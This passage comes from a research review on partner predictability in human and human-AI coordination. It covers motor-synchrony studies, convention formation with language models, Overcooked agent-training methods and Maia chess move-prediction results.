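| The whole sequence | 40 | 0.85 and 0.88 cm (no significant difference) | 107 and 101 ms (p = 0.001) |
| Strength but not direction | 39 | 0.88 and 0.84 cm (no significant difference) | 102 and 97 ms (p = 0.129) |

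When the participants could predict the pull, a variable partner no longer made their aim worse. But their synchrony was still worse with a variable partner, even though the partner, a confederate, repeated exactly the same sequence. Sabu and colleagues suggest that people can use predictability in the shared part of the task only when the partner's movements vary little.

The difference is only 6 milliseconds. The confederates also had different movements to make in the two groups, so they may have contributed some of the delay. The third experiment makes the pattern harder to interpret, because the partner was less predictable there, yet the difference in synchrony was not significant. The Bayes factor for "no difference" over "some difference" was only 1.25, so this result doesn't show that the difference had disappeared.

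If the finding is real, it counts slightly against agents with a wide repertoire, skilled or not. A partner may know exactly which of an agent's fifty movements comes next and still find it harder to keep time with that agent than with one that has only five. A predictability score would not measure this difficulty in coordinating.

### Skilled partners and familiar ones

The experiments in the 2017 review vary the skill of the forecaster, not the skill of the person being forecast, so they can't show whether skill makes people easier to predict. Expert footballers, for example, are better than novices at predicting the direction of a kick from the kicker's body, and studies of basketball and darts have similar findings. Vesper and colleagues connect these results to a theory that people predict a movement with the motor plans they would use to make it. If so, a movement is harder to predict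 for someone who has never learned it, and an ordinary person should find an expert's specialised movements harder to predict than ordinary ones.

An expert who relied only on their own motor plans would misjudge beginners. In *Joint action coordination in expert-novice pairs*, Wolf, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018) tested whether this happens by asking skilled pianists to play duets with novices. Some pianists had the score of the novice's part, and some were already familiar with the novice's playing. Knowing the score improved coordination in passages that looked difficult from the score, and knowing the novice's playing improved it in the rest of the duet.

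So the pianists could anticipate poor timing if they knew which passages were hard or had learned the novice's habits. This weakens the argument that mistakes make ordinary people unpredictable, because some mistakes come at predictable places. But the forecasters were experts with years of experience of difficult passages, and the partners were all novices. The study therefore can't show whether a skilled partner would have been easier to follow, or whether novices could have followed an expert.

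The motor-plan theory also implies that people should be especially good at forecasting themselves, since their own motor plans fit their movements best. The 2017 review mentions a related result from rowing, in which researchers turned the forces and movements on a rowing machine into sound. Listeners could reliably tell their own rowing from other people's. This shows that people pick up individual differences in movement from very little information, although recognising oneself is not the same as forecasting oneself. The result fits the earlier point that an agent which copies its particular partner may be the easiest to predict.

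Similarity also seems to affect how much people keep a partner in mind. In one common task, two people sit side by side, and each presses a key for one of two shapes. The shape's position on the screen is irrelevant, but people respond more slowly when their own shape appears on the partner's side. This delay typically vanishes when they do their half of the task alone, so researchers treat it as a sign that people represent the partner's actions along with their own. Van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt (2022), in *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*, found a smaller delay when the partner's actions were unpredictable. They also cite experiments with human, robot and object partners, in which the delay was typically larger the more the partner seemed to act intentionally. People may therefore pay more attention to a human-like agent, although the task doesn't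 measure whether they predict it better.

### Language models that talk like people

Speakers in a conversation also have to predict how the listener will understand a description. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, using tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure, and the other had to pick it out of a grid. The partners swapped roles every turn and described each of ten figures five times over 50 rounds. In the first experiment, 109 students played with another student or with GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, without being told which. The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play each other.

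Pairs of students chose the right figure 81% of the time in the first block of ten rounds and 93% in the last. Their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6 as they settled on short labels such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 started at only 56% but reached 99% by the fourth block, with descriptions that stayed at almost 60 words and relied heavily on geometry. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70% by the end. Students often proposed a short label that the model didn't adopt.

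This resembles the private conventions of agents trained in self-play, although the GPT-5 copies developed theirs during the game. Players of each kind could coordinate with each other. The copies scored low in the first block, which suggests that they weren't just relying on identical first impressions.

Jones and colleagues then tried to make GPT-5 more typical with a prompt telling it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The second experiment had 142 participants, who formed 32 human pairs and 78 mixed pairs of one person and GPT-5, half with the original prompt and half with the new one. With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were not longer than those in human pairs. Accuracy was higher than with the original prompt, although the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.04), and was still well below that of human pairs (p <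 0.001). Mixed pairs also reused fewer of their earlier words for the same figure.

Participants thought the human-like version was a person 59% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. So the prompt made the model seem human enough to confuse people about what they were talking to, but they still coordinated measurably worse with it than two people did with each other. This is the risk of misleading resemblance described at the end of the last section.

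Jones and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from differences in how people and models interpret the figures. If a person sees a dancer where the model sees a kneeling archer, a short label helps neither. If so, typical style is only part of typical behaviour, and perhaps the easier part to copy. The experiment tested one model at a low reasoning setting in October 2025, and newer models may interpret pictures more like people do. The researchers also tuned the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, where a label that baffles humans could still succeed.

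Vaduguru and others found that vision-language models didn't form conventions with a partner unless they were trained to. After training that rewarded successful communication and short messages, the models formed conventions with human listeners. The model was always the speaker, so this was an easier test than a game with alternating roles. Still, the agent became easier to understand through training for that goal, rather than training to sound like an average person.

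### Matching an agent to a particular person

In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) varied the person each agent was supposed to resemble by giving 200 language-model agents individual life stories and personalities. They then compared the agents' judgements with those of 241 people. In the task, taken from the party game *Wavelength*, a player sees a cue, such as "beach", and places it on a line between two ends, such as "calm" and "crowded". The human participants had to guess where a like-minded peer would put the cue, while the agents gave their own placements. Nobody communicated or received feedback.

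The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) measures how close two sets of placements are. With every line scaled from 0 to 1,

TUX = average of (1 − |person's placement − agent's placement|)

Li and colleagues matched each person with the agent nearest to them on eight traits, including extraversion, empathy and narcissism. In the main analysis, which averages over six cues and uses agents running on Qwen3-14B, these pairs scored 0.667 on average, against 0.651 for a baseline that averaged over all the agents. The difference is statistically reliable (p < 0.001), but the typical gap on a 100-point line shrank only from about 35 points to 33.

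The absolute scores are also less impressive than they look. If two players place their markers at random, they will be a third of the line apart on average, which gives a TUX of 0.667. An agent that always chose the middle would score 0.75 on average against people whose answers were spread evenly along the line. Real answers may not be spread evenly, so neither figure is a strict benchmark for this experiment. But the index rewards moderate answers, so an agent could score highly without understanding its partner.

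The results for participants' confidence fit this reading. Confidence was the strongest predictor of TUX in the fullest statistical model, and more confident people matched the agents less well. Li and colleagues found that these people tended to make more extreme or idiosyncratic placements. All the predictors together explained only 19% of the variation in TUX.

The matching result is more informative about the choice between typical and expert behaviour. It suggests that resembling the particular partner helps a little more than resembling an arbitrary person, at least when the agent gets its personality from a written profile. The task has no experts, because there is no right answer to how calm a beach is. The participants were guessing the answer of an imagined peer, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have forecast an agent they knew to be a machine.

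## The Overcooked experiments

People usually try to predict what a partner will do so that they can get a job done together. Much of the research on how AI agents work with strangers uses the cooking game *Overcooked*. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, working with a partner one has never met or trained with. Most of these experiments measure how much soup a pair delivers, not how well people predict the agent.

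### The game

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, no matter who makes it. A cook can hold only one item at a time, and the onions and plates never run out. A game with an AI partner lasts 400 steps, or about a minute.

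The five kitchens pose different problems:

| Kitchen | Problem for the pair | Human games used |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and easily bump into each other | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is close to the onions and the other to the serving counter, so each has different jobs they can do quickly | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks walk round a narrow loop and block each other unless both go the same way | 16 |
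| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach only the onions and plates, the other only the pots and the serving counter | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | The cooks can carry onions round a long loop, but it is faster to pass them across the counter | 15 |

Coordination Ring is the layout that most clearly depends on convention. Moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise work equally well, so a cook can't predict from skill alone which way a stranger will go. In Asymmetric Advantages, by contrast, a cook can work out who should do what by studying the layout.

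### Copying ordinary players and training with them

The human games came from pairs recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Carroll and colleagues dropped games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone (fewer than 11 soups in Cramped Room). The clones therefore copy people who cooperated at least passably and were somewhat better players than the full group of recruits.

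One clone served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues trained five versions of each and chose a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher, because they expected a copy to play a little worse than a real person. Both clones normally picked their actions at random according to the probabilities they had learned, so "typical" in this experiment means a random draw from the recorded players' behaviour.

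The clone could also play as an agent itself. Its rivals learned by trial and error. One trained by self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and a copy of the best, with slightly altered settings, regularly replaced the worst. The last trained with the clone as its partner. If J(A, B) is the average score when A and B cook together, the main objectives are:

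clone: maximise the average of log p(recorded human action | situation)

self-play agent: maximise J(agent, copy of itself)

clone-trained agent: maximise J(agent, clone)

The clone is trained to imitate people and isn't rewarded for making soup, while the agent trained with it is rewarded for soup whether or not it acts like a person. In most kitchens, an agent trained with the clone from the start learned to let the clone do the cooking. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and gradually bringing in the clone.

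With the proxy as partner, the agents from self-play and population-based training scored far below what they achieved with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both of them and the clone itself. The clone usually scored higher than the self-play and population-based agents, but well below an agent trained with the proxy itself, whose score showed what was possible with that partner.

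Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) report a similar mismatch in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their simulations of Forced Coordination, a population-trained agent delivered 4.3 soups when paired with a copy of itself, but 1.4 when paired with a clone-trained partner.

Testing agents with the proxy as their partner favours imitation about as much as a test can. The clone and the proxy learned by the same method from the same group of players, and Carroll and colleagues think the clone is probably more like the proxy than like a real person. Pairing them amounts to having two ordinary players work together. Even so, the proxy did better with an agent that had learned to make up for an ordinary player's weaknesses than with the clone. This result supports designing agents around people's typical behaviour, but it counts against having the agent behave that way itself, at least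 if the aim is to make more soup.

A side experiment tested clones that always took their most probable action, like the agent in the earlier calculation that always fetched a plate and was the easiest to predict. Carroll and colleagues needed such clones for planning agents, which search for the best sequence of actions and can't easily handle a partner who acts at random. A planner that knew its partner's exact policy did well, but one that prepared for one clone and then met the other often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Neither partner's behaviour had any randomness, so a repeated situation always led to the same two responses, and the consistency that may make an agent easy to predict left the pair unable to break the deadlock.

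### The same agents with real people

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five kitchens, with each person paired with only one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as its best rival in the other two. Agent type had a significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the clone-trained agent beat the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people had scored together.

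Carroll and colleagues excluded from these figures 41 games in which people hardly tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). I would not read much into that change by itself, but it puts the size of the lead in doubt.

The clone did not take part in this study. Carroll and colleagues argue that it would have scored lower than the clone-trained agent, because imitators rarely outperform the people they copy. That is a reasonable guess about the score, but it leaves open whether people would have found the clone easier to anticipate, which is the argument for typical behaviour.

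### Collisions and an ignored pot

The agents' failures are more informative on this point. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually moved in only one direction for any given part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so they often kept colliding with the agent until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, whereas people generally use both. It stood waiting for its partner to deliver the soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

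A collision doesn't always mean the human made a wrong forecast. A person can foresee a collision and have no room to avoid it, or expect the agent to step aside at the last moment. The ignored pot involves two mistakes. The agent's policy suited a partner who would serve from the top pot, and the human presumably didn't expect a cook to stand idle next to work that needed doing. Carroll and colleagues offer these descriptions as speculation from watching the games, and nobody asked the players what they had expected.

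Some people did learn to predict the agents, though, within a game of about a minute. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same path, even when the human was standing in the way and another path was free. Players noticed this during the game and kept that corner clear. This matches the earlier calculation for an agent with unusual but consistent habits.

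Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's learning during play explains why the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. The proxy never learns, so it keeps walking into a partner that doesn't give way. A person stops after a few collisions, but then does all the adapting.

The clone-trained agent was more flexible. When it carried a plate to a finished soup, it took the shortest path even if a person was in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to follow the direction the person had chosen. Someone working with this agent has less need to predict its actions because it adapts to what they do, so flexibility can partly replace predictability. However, two flexible partners may block each other by stepping aside in the same direction, as people sometimes do in corridors.

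Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each agent's policy predicted what the humans did. The self-play and population-trained agents' policies were poor forecasts, and the clones' were decent. This confirms that the self-play and population-trained agents behaved unlike people, but it doesn't measure how much they surprised people. An agent can be a terrible model of people and still surprise them only mildly. Suppose half of people walk clockwise, and an agent always does. A person who expects either direction with equal probability feels one bit of surprise at the agent's choice. The agent's policy, used as a forecast of the person, gives zero probability to what half of people do, which would count as infinite surprise. Carroll and colleagues set a minimum probability of 1 in 1,000, and with that floor the average surprise is still about five bits.

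### Good partners without human recordings

If the clone-trained agent succeeded because it had met ordinary behaviour, human recordings should be hard to replace. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind replaced them with partners trained by self-play. They trained 32 agents from different random starting points, so that the agents would settle on different conventions, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 versions, whose policies were frozen so that the new agent had to adapt to them. The researchers call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

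Practising with half-trained and untrained partners greatly improved the agent's results. In simulated games with a model trained to imitate human players, the agent delivered 10.6 soups, while a version that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With a partner that had learned nothing, the two agents delivered 8.6 and 1.0, so practising only with competent partners apparently prepares an agent badly for an incompetent one.

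Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with partners of every type. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a clone-trained agent, a self-play agent or an agent from a co-trained population (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to each of the others, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The comparison may understate the value of training with human recordings, because Strouse and colleagues had only five games per kitchen to clone, about two-thirds as many time steps as Carroll and colleagues had.

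The winning agent came closest to people in how it used the pots. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite about 55% of the time, and people used theirs about 57% of the time. All the other agents, including the clone-trained one, strongly favoured a single pot. The winning agent had never seen a human, so it presumably used both pots because that is a sensible way to work with a partner who might turn up at either. But it moved much more than people, who rarely moved. It moved about 35% of the time overall, and more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it coordinated its movements better with people and collided with them less often.

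Participants' comments suggest that people like a partner who adapts to them but is also steady enough for them to adapt to. One participant praised partners that seemed to know "they needed to move around me", and said others got stuck until the participant moved. The same participant thought the work went best when a partner chose a role and stuck with it, leaving the other role free. Another complained that some partners were so "chaotic" that there was no way to adapt to them.

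One result hints that using human recordings has a benefit the score doesn't measure. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from the co-trained population, yet they clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). Perhaps it was easier to follow, but its flexibility could explain the preference just as well, since the ratings don't show why people preferred it.

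### Which strangers should an agent practise with?

Fictitious Co-Play keeps the form of Carroll and colleagues' objective and changes only the partner, so the agent maximises the average of J(agent, partner) over a pool of machine partners. How well the agent works with a person then depends on whether the pool contains a partner that plays like that person.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show how a pool of training partners can miss human preferences. They built a kitchen in which the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, which is more efficient, so the agent had never trained with a partner who dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes. When a human did this, the agent kept adding onions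 to the human's pot, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

Yu and colleagues therefore gave the training partners private tastes. In a simplified form, a partner's hidden reward is

w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

They drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set of weights, and removed near-duplicates. The final agent learned to earn the real reward alongside the remaining partners. It scored higher than agents trained with earlier methods when paired with models that imitate human players, hand-written partners, and real people, who also rated it the most helpful.

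The method's mathematical guarantee covers only fixed policies. Yu and colleagues prove that for any such policy, however eccentric, some hidden reward would produce it. A person who changes strategy halfway through because of something the agent did has no fixed policy, and Carroll and colleagues saw people learning in this way. The agent itself is still trained to pursue the real reward, so it learns to work with eccentric cooks but has no incentive to behave eccentrically.

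Sarkar and colleagues looked for partners with different conventions rather than different tastes. They built a pool of eight, one at a time. Players of each new convention had to score well with each other and badly with players of the earlier ones. Two cooks who take different paths to the same pot still work well together, so this test rightly counts them as following the same convention.

On its own, however, the objective rewards sabotage. A cook might put a plate in an odd place as a secret signal, then ruin the game if its partner didn't respond. The two conventions would then look incompatible even if they divided the work the same way. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, discourages this by starting some games with a mixture of partners and continuing them with players of the same convention, so that a saboteur would hurt its own score.

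Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, prevent sabotage in another way. They first trained a model to imitate a variety of cooperative artificial partners, then froze it. A second program searches among the partners that this model can produce for those with the largest regret:

regret = J(partner, copy of the partner) − J(partner, agent)

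If a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, its regret is 60, so the agent can learn from it. A partner that scores zero with everybody has zero regret and is not useful for practice. As the agent improves, the search shifts to partners that expose its remaining weaknesses. With real people, the resulting agent scored higher than agents from five earlier methods, including Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent.

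These methods all make agents better partners by broadening the range of behaviour they can cope with. None of them requires the agent to act like an ordinary person, and most of the training partners aren't modelled on people.

### A human expert in the same kitchen

Sarkar and colleagues also come closest to testing an expert partner. In Coordination Ring, 25 people recruited online delivered an average of 3.68 soups per game with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without the safeguard against sabotage, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. Eight other people played in person with all the AI agents and then with a human expert who had trained to adapt to different styles of play. They averaged 3.25 soups with the expert, significantly fewer than people delivered with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045). In Cramped Room, the CoMeDi agent's advantage over the expert was clearer (p <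 0.0001).

These figures show that at least one skilled, adaptable human was a much better partner in Coordination Ring than most of the agents. No ordinary player took the expert's place, so we can't tell whether expertise made this person easier to work with than an ordinary player would have been. The expert had also practised adapting to others, so the score doesn't separate skill at cooking from skill at adapting. Both samples were small, with eight people and only one expert.

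The recordings also give a rough picture of what typical players do. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match the situations in the CoMeDi agent's games to the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the same convention, three mostly followed another and two a third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The plain self-play agent had learned the majority's convention, yet it had the lowest score. Knowing the most common convention was apparently not enough, because even the people who mostly followed it sometimes departed from it, and the agent had to cope when they did. The CoMeDi agent may have nudged people towards one convention in the games used for this classification.

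After playing with each agent, people rated it on items such as whether it was consistent and whether its actions were human-like. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent got the best ratings on every item, although it had learned nothing from human data. These ratings are relevant to predictability because consistency is related to the agent's own randomness in the earlier formula, and human-likeness to the mismatch with what people expect. But people tend to rate everything about a partner more highly after a good game, and a player can call an agent consistent without having known what it would do next.

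One person was delighted that the agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future", which praises how well it predicted them rather than how predictable it was. Another noticed that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". Sarkar and colleagues explain that the agent has no memory and chooses its action from the current situation alone. It may therefore drop a convention that it and the human have just established. This agent, which people otherwise liked, shares that weakness with the agent that makes a fresh draw for every soup.

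### Unfamiliar kitchens, and skill as a clue

Most of these agents trained in the same kitchens where people later tested them. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, excluding the original five. Its partners again differed in convention and skill. The agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which it could do reliably only if it could predict its partner's next action.

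The 73 participants each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Pairs scored highest with the new agent, even though four of the others had trained in those kitchens. One game that short leaves little time to learn a partner's habits, so this is close to a test of how well partners play together when they first meet.

The survey again included consistency and human-likeness, but the advantages Zhang and colleagues claim for their agent are that people found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. As in the earlier surveys, people made these judgements after the game, and nobody had to predict the agent's next move.

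More varied partners don't always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool differed in the actions they chose, with zero meaning identical behaviour. The CoMeDi pool scored 0.43 and their own pool scored 0.30, yet their agent worked better with people. It seems to matter whether the partners differ in the ways that people differ, and the varied kitchens probably helped too.

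The next-state predictions are also rare evidence on whether skilled people vary less. The agent predicted its human partners' movements better than chance, and did so more accurately when the human performed better. That fits the argument that practice removes mistakes and makes behaviour more regular. But the agent had learned from artificial partners that were themselves trained to score highly, so it may simply have been better at predicting competent play. A human novice might find the same skilled player hard to predict. The score also measures the whole game, and a game that goes well probably contains fewer of the confused situations where anyone is hard to predict.

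The agent used its estimate of the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot already held two onions and the other held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer, emptier pot, since it could rely on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to complete the soup that needed only one more onion. To predict the agent's choice, a human partner would have to know its estimate of their skill.

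### Weak clones and undemanding kitchens

The evidence about typical behaviour in this game depends heavily on clones that are not very good. Carroll and colleagues' clones needed the random-action rule mentioned earlier to free them when they got stuck. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored well below average people and were poor models of them. The agents trained with these clones also did less well in those two kitchens. Strouse and colleagues' clones worked without the random-action rule but were also weaker there.

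A faulty clone distorts the comparison in two ways. It makes imitation look worse than it might be, because people don't typically freeze in front of a wall. When it serves as the proxy, it is also a poor stand-in for people, mainly because it can't learn its partner's habits. Seven years after the original study, Zhang and colleagues still trained their proxies on the recordings Carroll and colleagues released. The studies with real people are much more trustworthy, but none of those described here paired people with a clone.

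Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), who designed a successor called *OvercookedV2*, argue that the original kitchen layouts test little coordination. They think agents fail with strangers mainly because strangers lead them into situations the agents never met in training. Carroll and colleagues had already considered a version of this explanation. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with a clone exposes an agent to more situations, and it might not matter whether the clone resembles a human.

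Carroll and colleagues doubted this because their planning agents, which can calculate a response to any situation, also did badly when they assumed an optimal partner. That is a fair point, but those planners were tested in only two kitchens and failed largely because they expected people to move faster than they do. The success of Fictitious Co-Play is evidence against their doubt, since its training partners were varied but not human. So is an earlier finding, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that self-play across many different kitchens was enough to produce an agent that worked well with people.

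I find the case that unfamiliar situations caused the failures fairly strong. If an agent stands beside the top pot because it has never seen anyone fill the bottom one, the problem is in its training, and the lost soup may have little to do with how well the human can predict the agent. After a few seconds, the human may know that the agent will stay there.

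## Records of chess, Go and Diplomacy games

The kitchen clones learned from very few recorded games, so some of their failures may come from a lack of data rather than from imitation itself. Chess has far better records, with over a billion games played on the website Lichess, where each player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. Researchers can therefore compare what ordinary and expert players do in similar positions and measure how regular each group's moves are. In this research, though, a computer program predicts the moves, not a person.

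### Naming a player's next move

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, nine neural networks that imitate chess players of different strengths. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900, while the average Lichess player is rated about 1525. Each network estimates the probability of every possible next move from the position and the last six moves by each side. Unlike ordinary chess programs, it doesn't search through possible replies.

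Maia's score is its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the person played the move Maia rated most likely. The test leaves out each player's first five moves, which many people have memorized, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. Players have over 30 legal moves per turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so even 50% is far better than random guessing.

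Each Maia network did best on players near the level it had learned from, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. The best version of Leela, a program that taught itself chess by self-play, reached 46%. Stockfish, which relies on deep search, managed 33–41%. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as an input. They compared all these programs on the same positions:

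| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

These figures can't get close to 100%, because different people choose different moves in the same position. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same person doesn't always choose the same move.

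### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a weak player

Chess websites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far ahead it can look, but this doesn't make it play like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 depths, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest versions made the best predictions for players at almost every level, even though they play far better than those players. Stopping Leela's training early didn't make it play like a weak person either. One half-trained version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

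The likely reason is that two players can lose equally often while making different mistakes. An engine that looks two moves ahead finds every capture within that range but nothing beyond it. A human beginner might plan a five-move attack and overlook a bishop on the far side of the board. Capping an agent's ability, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose, can therefore control how often it fails without making it fail in the same situations as people.

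However, typical and strong players choose the same move in most positions. The Maia networks trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players predict the same move in 65% of positions, and some of the difference is probably noise from training them separately. In Maia-2, changing the player's rating while keeping the opponent's fixed alters the predicted move in at most 22% of positions. So in nearly four out of five positions, a designer who wants an agent to play the most common move doesn't need to decide which rating level to imitate.

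Even superhuman play overlaps with typical play. The strongest Leela picks the same move as the 1100-rated Maia in 57% of positions and the 1900-rated Maia in 63%. But it matches at most 46% of the moves people made. The most common human move is evidently closer to good play than individual people's moves are, because people make different mistakes.

### Are strong players easier to predict?

The first Maia results suggest that stronger chess players are slightly more predictable. The models' peak accuracy in predicting moves rose by about two percentage points from the weakest rating band to the strongest. Good moves were easier to predict than bad ones, and moves were easier to predict in positions with one clearly best move than in positions with several good ones. These results support the argument that practice makes behaviour more regular.

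Maia-2, however, was slightly less accurate at predicting the moves of players rated over 2000 than those of players just below. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely moves that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain, was 4.30 for the weakest group, 3.90 for the middle one and 4.02 for the strongest. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the average surprise, which was 2.10, 1.96 and 2.01 bits respectively, so by this measure strong and weak players are almost equally hard to predict.

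More capable models have predicted strong players' moves more accurately. *Otter* (2026), whose model also uses time and the history of the game, reports accuracies of 54.7%, 56.3% and 57.1% for the three skill groups. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which scored 57.1% on a test where Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%.

Monroe and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing uncertainty that a better forecaster could remove from uncertainty that no forecaster could. Weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, and prediction accuracy seems to level off at around 50% however good the network is. Strong play is more consistent but harder to understand, and enlarging the network improved predictions of it several times more than predictions of weak play. Giving the network the previous positions helped most with weak players, probably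 because their earlier moves reveal what kind of player they are.

These two kinds of uncertainty correspond to randomness and mismatch, the two terms in the formula for surprise. Expert play seems less random, but the mismatch is larger when the forecaster doesn't understand the play.

Even Maia-3 became less accurate for players rated above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the players or the network. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, offers evidence that it is the network. Matilda uses an engine to evaluate the 16 moves with the highest Maia-3 probabilities, and learns to adjust those probabilities based on the evaluations. It also learns a little about each player's style. For players rated 2500–2600, accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 62.5%. For those over 3000, it rose from 61.1% to 68.4%, making them the most predictable group in the test. These figures include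 most of the opening moves, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones, and the top group contained only 105 people.

If this result holds up, the best players are very regular, but a forecaster has to calculate well to use that regularity to predict their moves. Ordinary players can't calculate as well as an engine. The regularity of experts is therefore a good argument for expert agents when their partners are also experts, but a much weaker one otherwise.

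Records of expert behaviour also need checking. Before filtering, engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76–98% of Carlson's samples of players rated above 3000. An agent trained on the unfiltered records would mostly learn to imitate machines.

All these figures pool many people, so some of the apparent randomness could be stable differences between players, each of whom might be quite predictable to someone who knew them. Carlson cites earlier research in which retraining Maia on one person's games raised its accuracy by 4–5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs far fewer because it starts from similar players whose habits the program has already learned. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.5%. Personal habits seem to explain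 some of the variation, but a lot remains even for a model trained on thousands of one person's games.

Openings may be an exception, since players learn them from books and follow something close to a shared convention. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia in predicting moves by tracking textbook advice such as castling early and controlling the centre. But the test used intermediate players' openings, a phase that Maia's own tests mostly leave out, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the game.

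### The likeliest move and the sampled move

A program that plays by imitation can either always choose the move to which it assigns the highest probability or draw a move at random according to its probabilities. These methods correspond to the first two meanings of "typical" given at the beginning. In chess, they differ in playing strength as well as in regularity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game involves 40 decisions, and that in each one 90% of players choose the sound move and 10% blunder. A program that samples moves as often as players choose them will blunder four times per game on average, as the players do. A program that always plays the most common move will never blunder in these decisions. But in a difficult position where 60% of players make the same mistake, it will make that mistake every time.

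*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia chess networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when set to favour their most likely moves, because this averages away individual mistakes. It also reports that the 1900-rated Maia seems weaker than the players it imitates in all but the fastest games, where people have hardly any time to plan. Strong players find some moves by calculating ahead, and a program that only recognises familiar patterns can't reproduce those moves.

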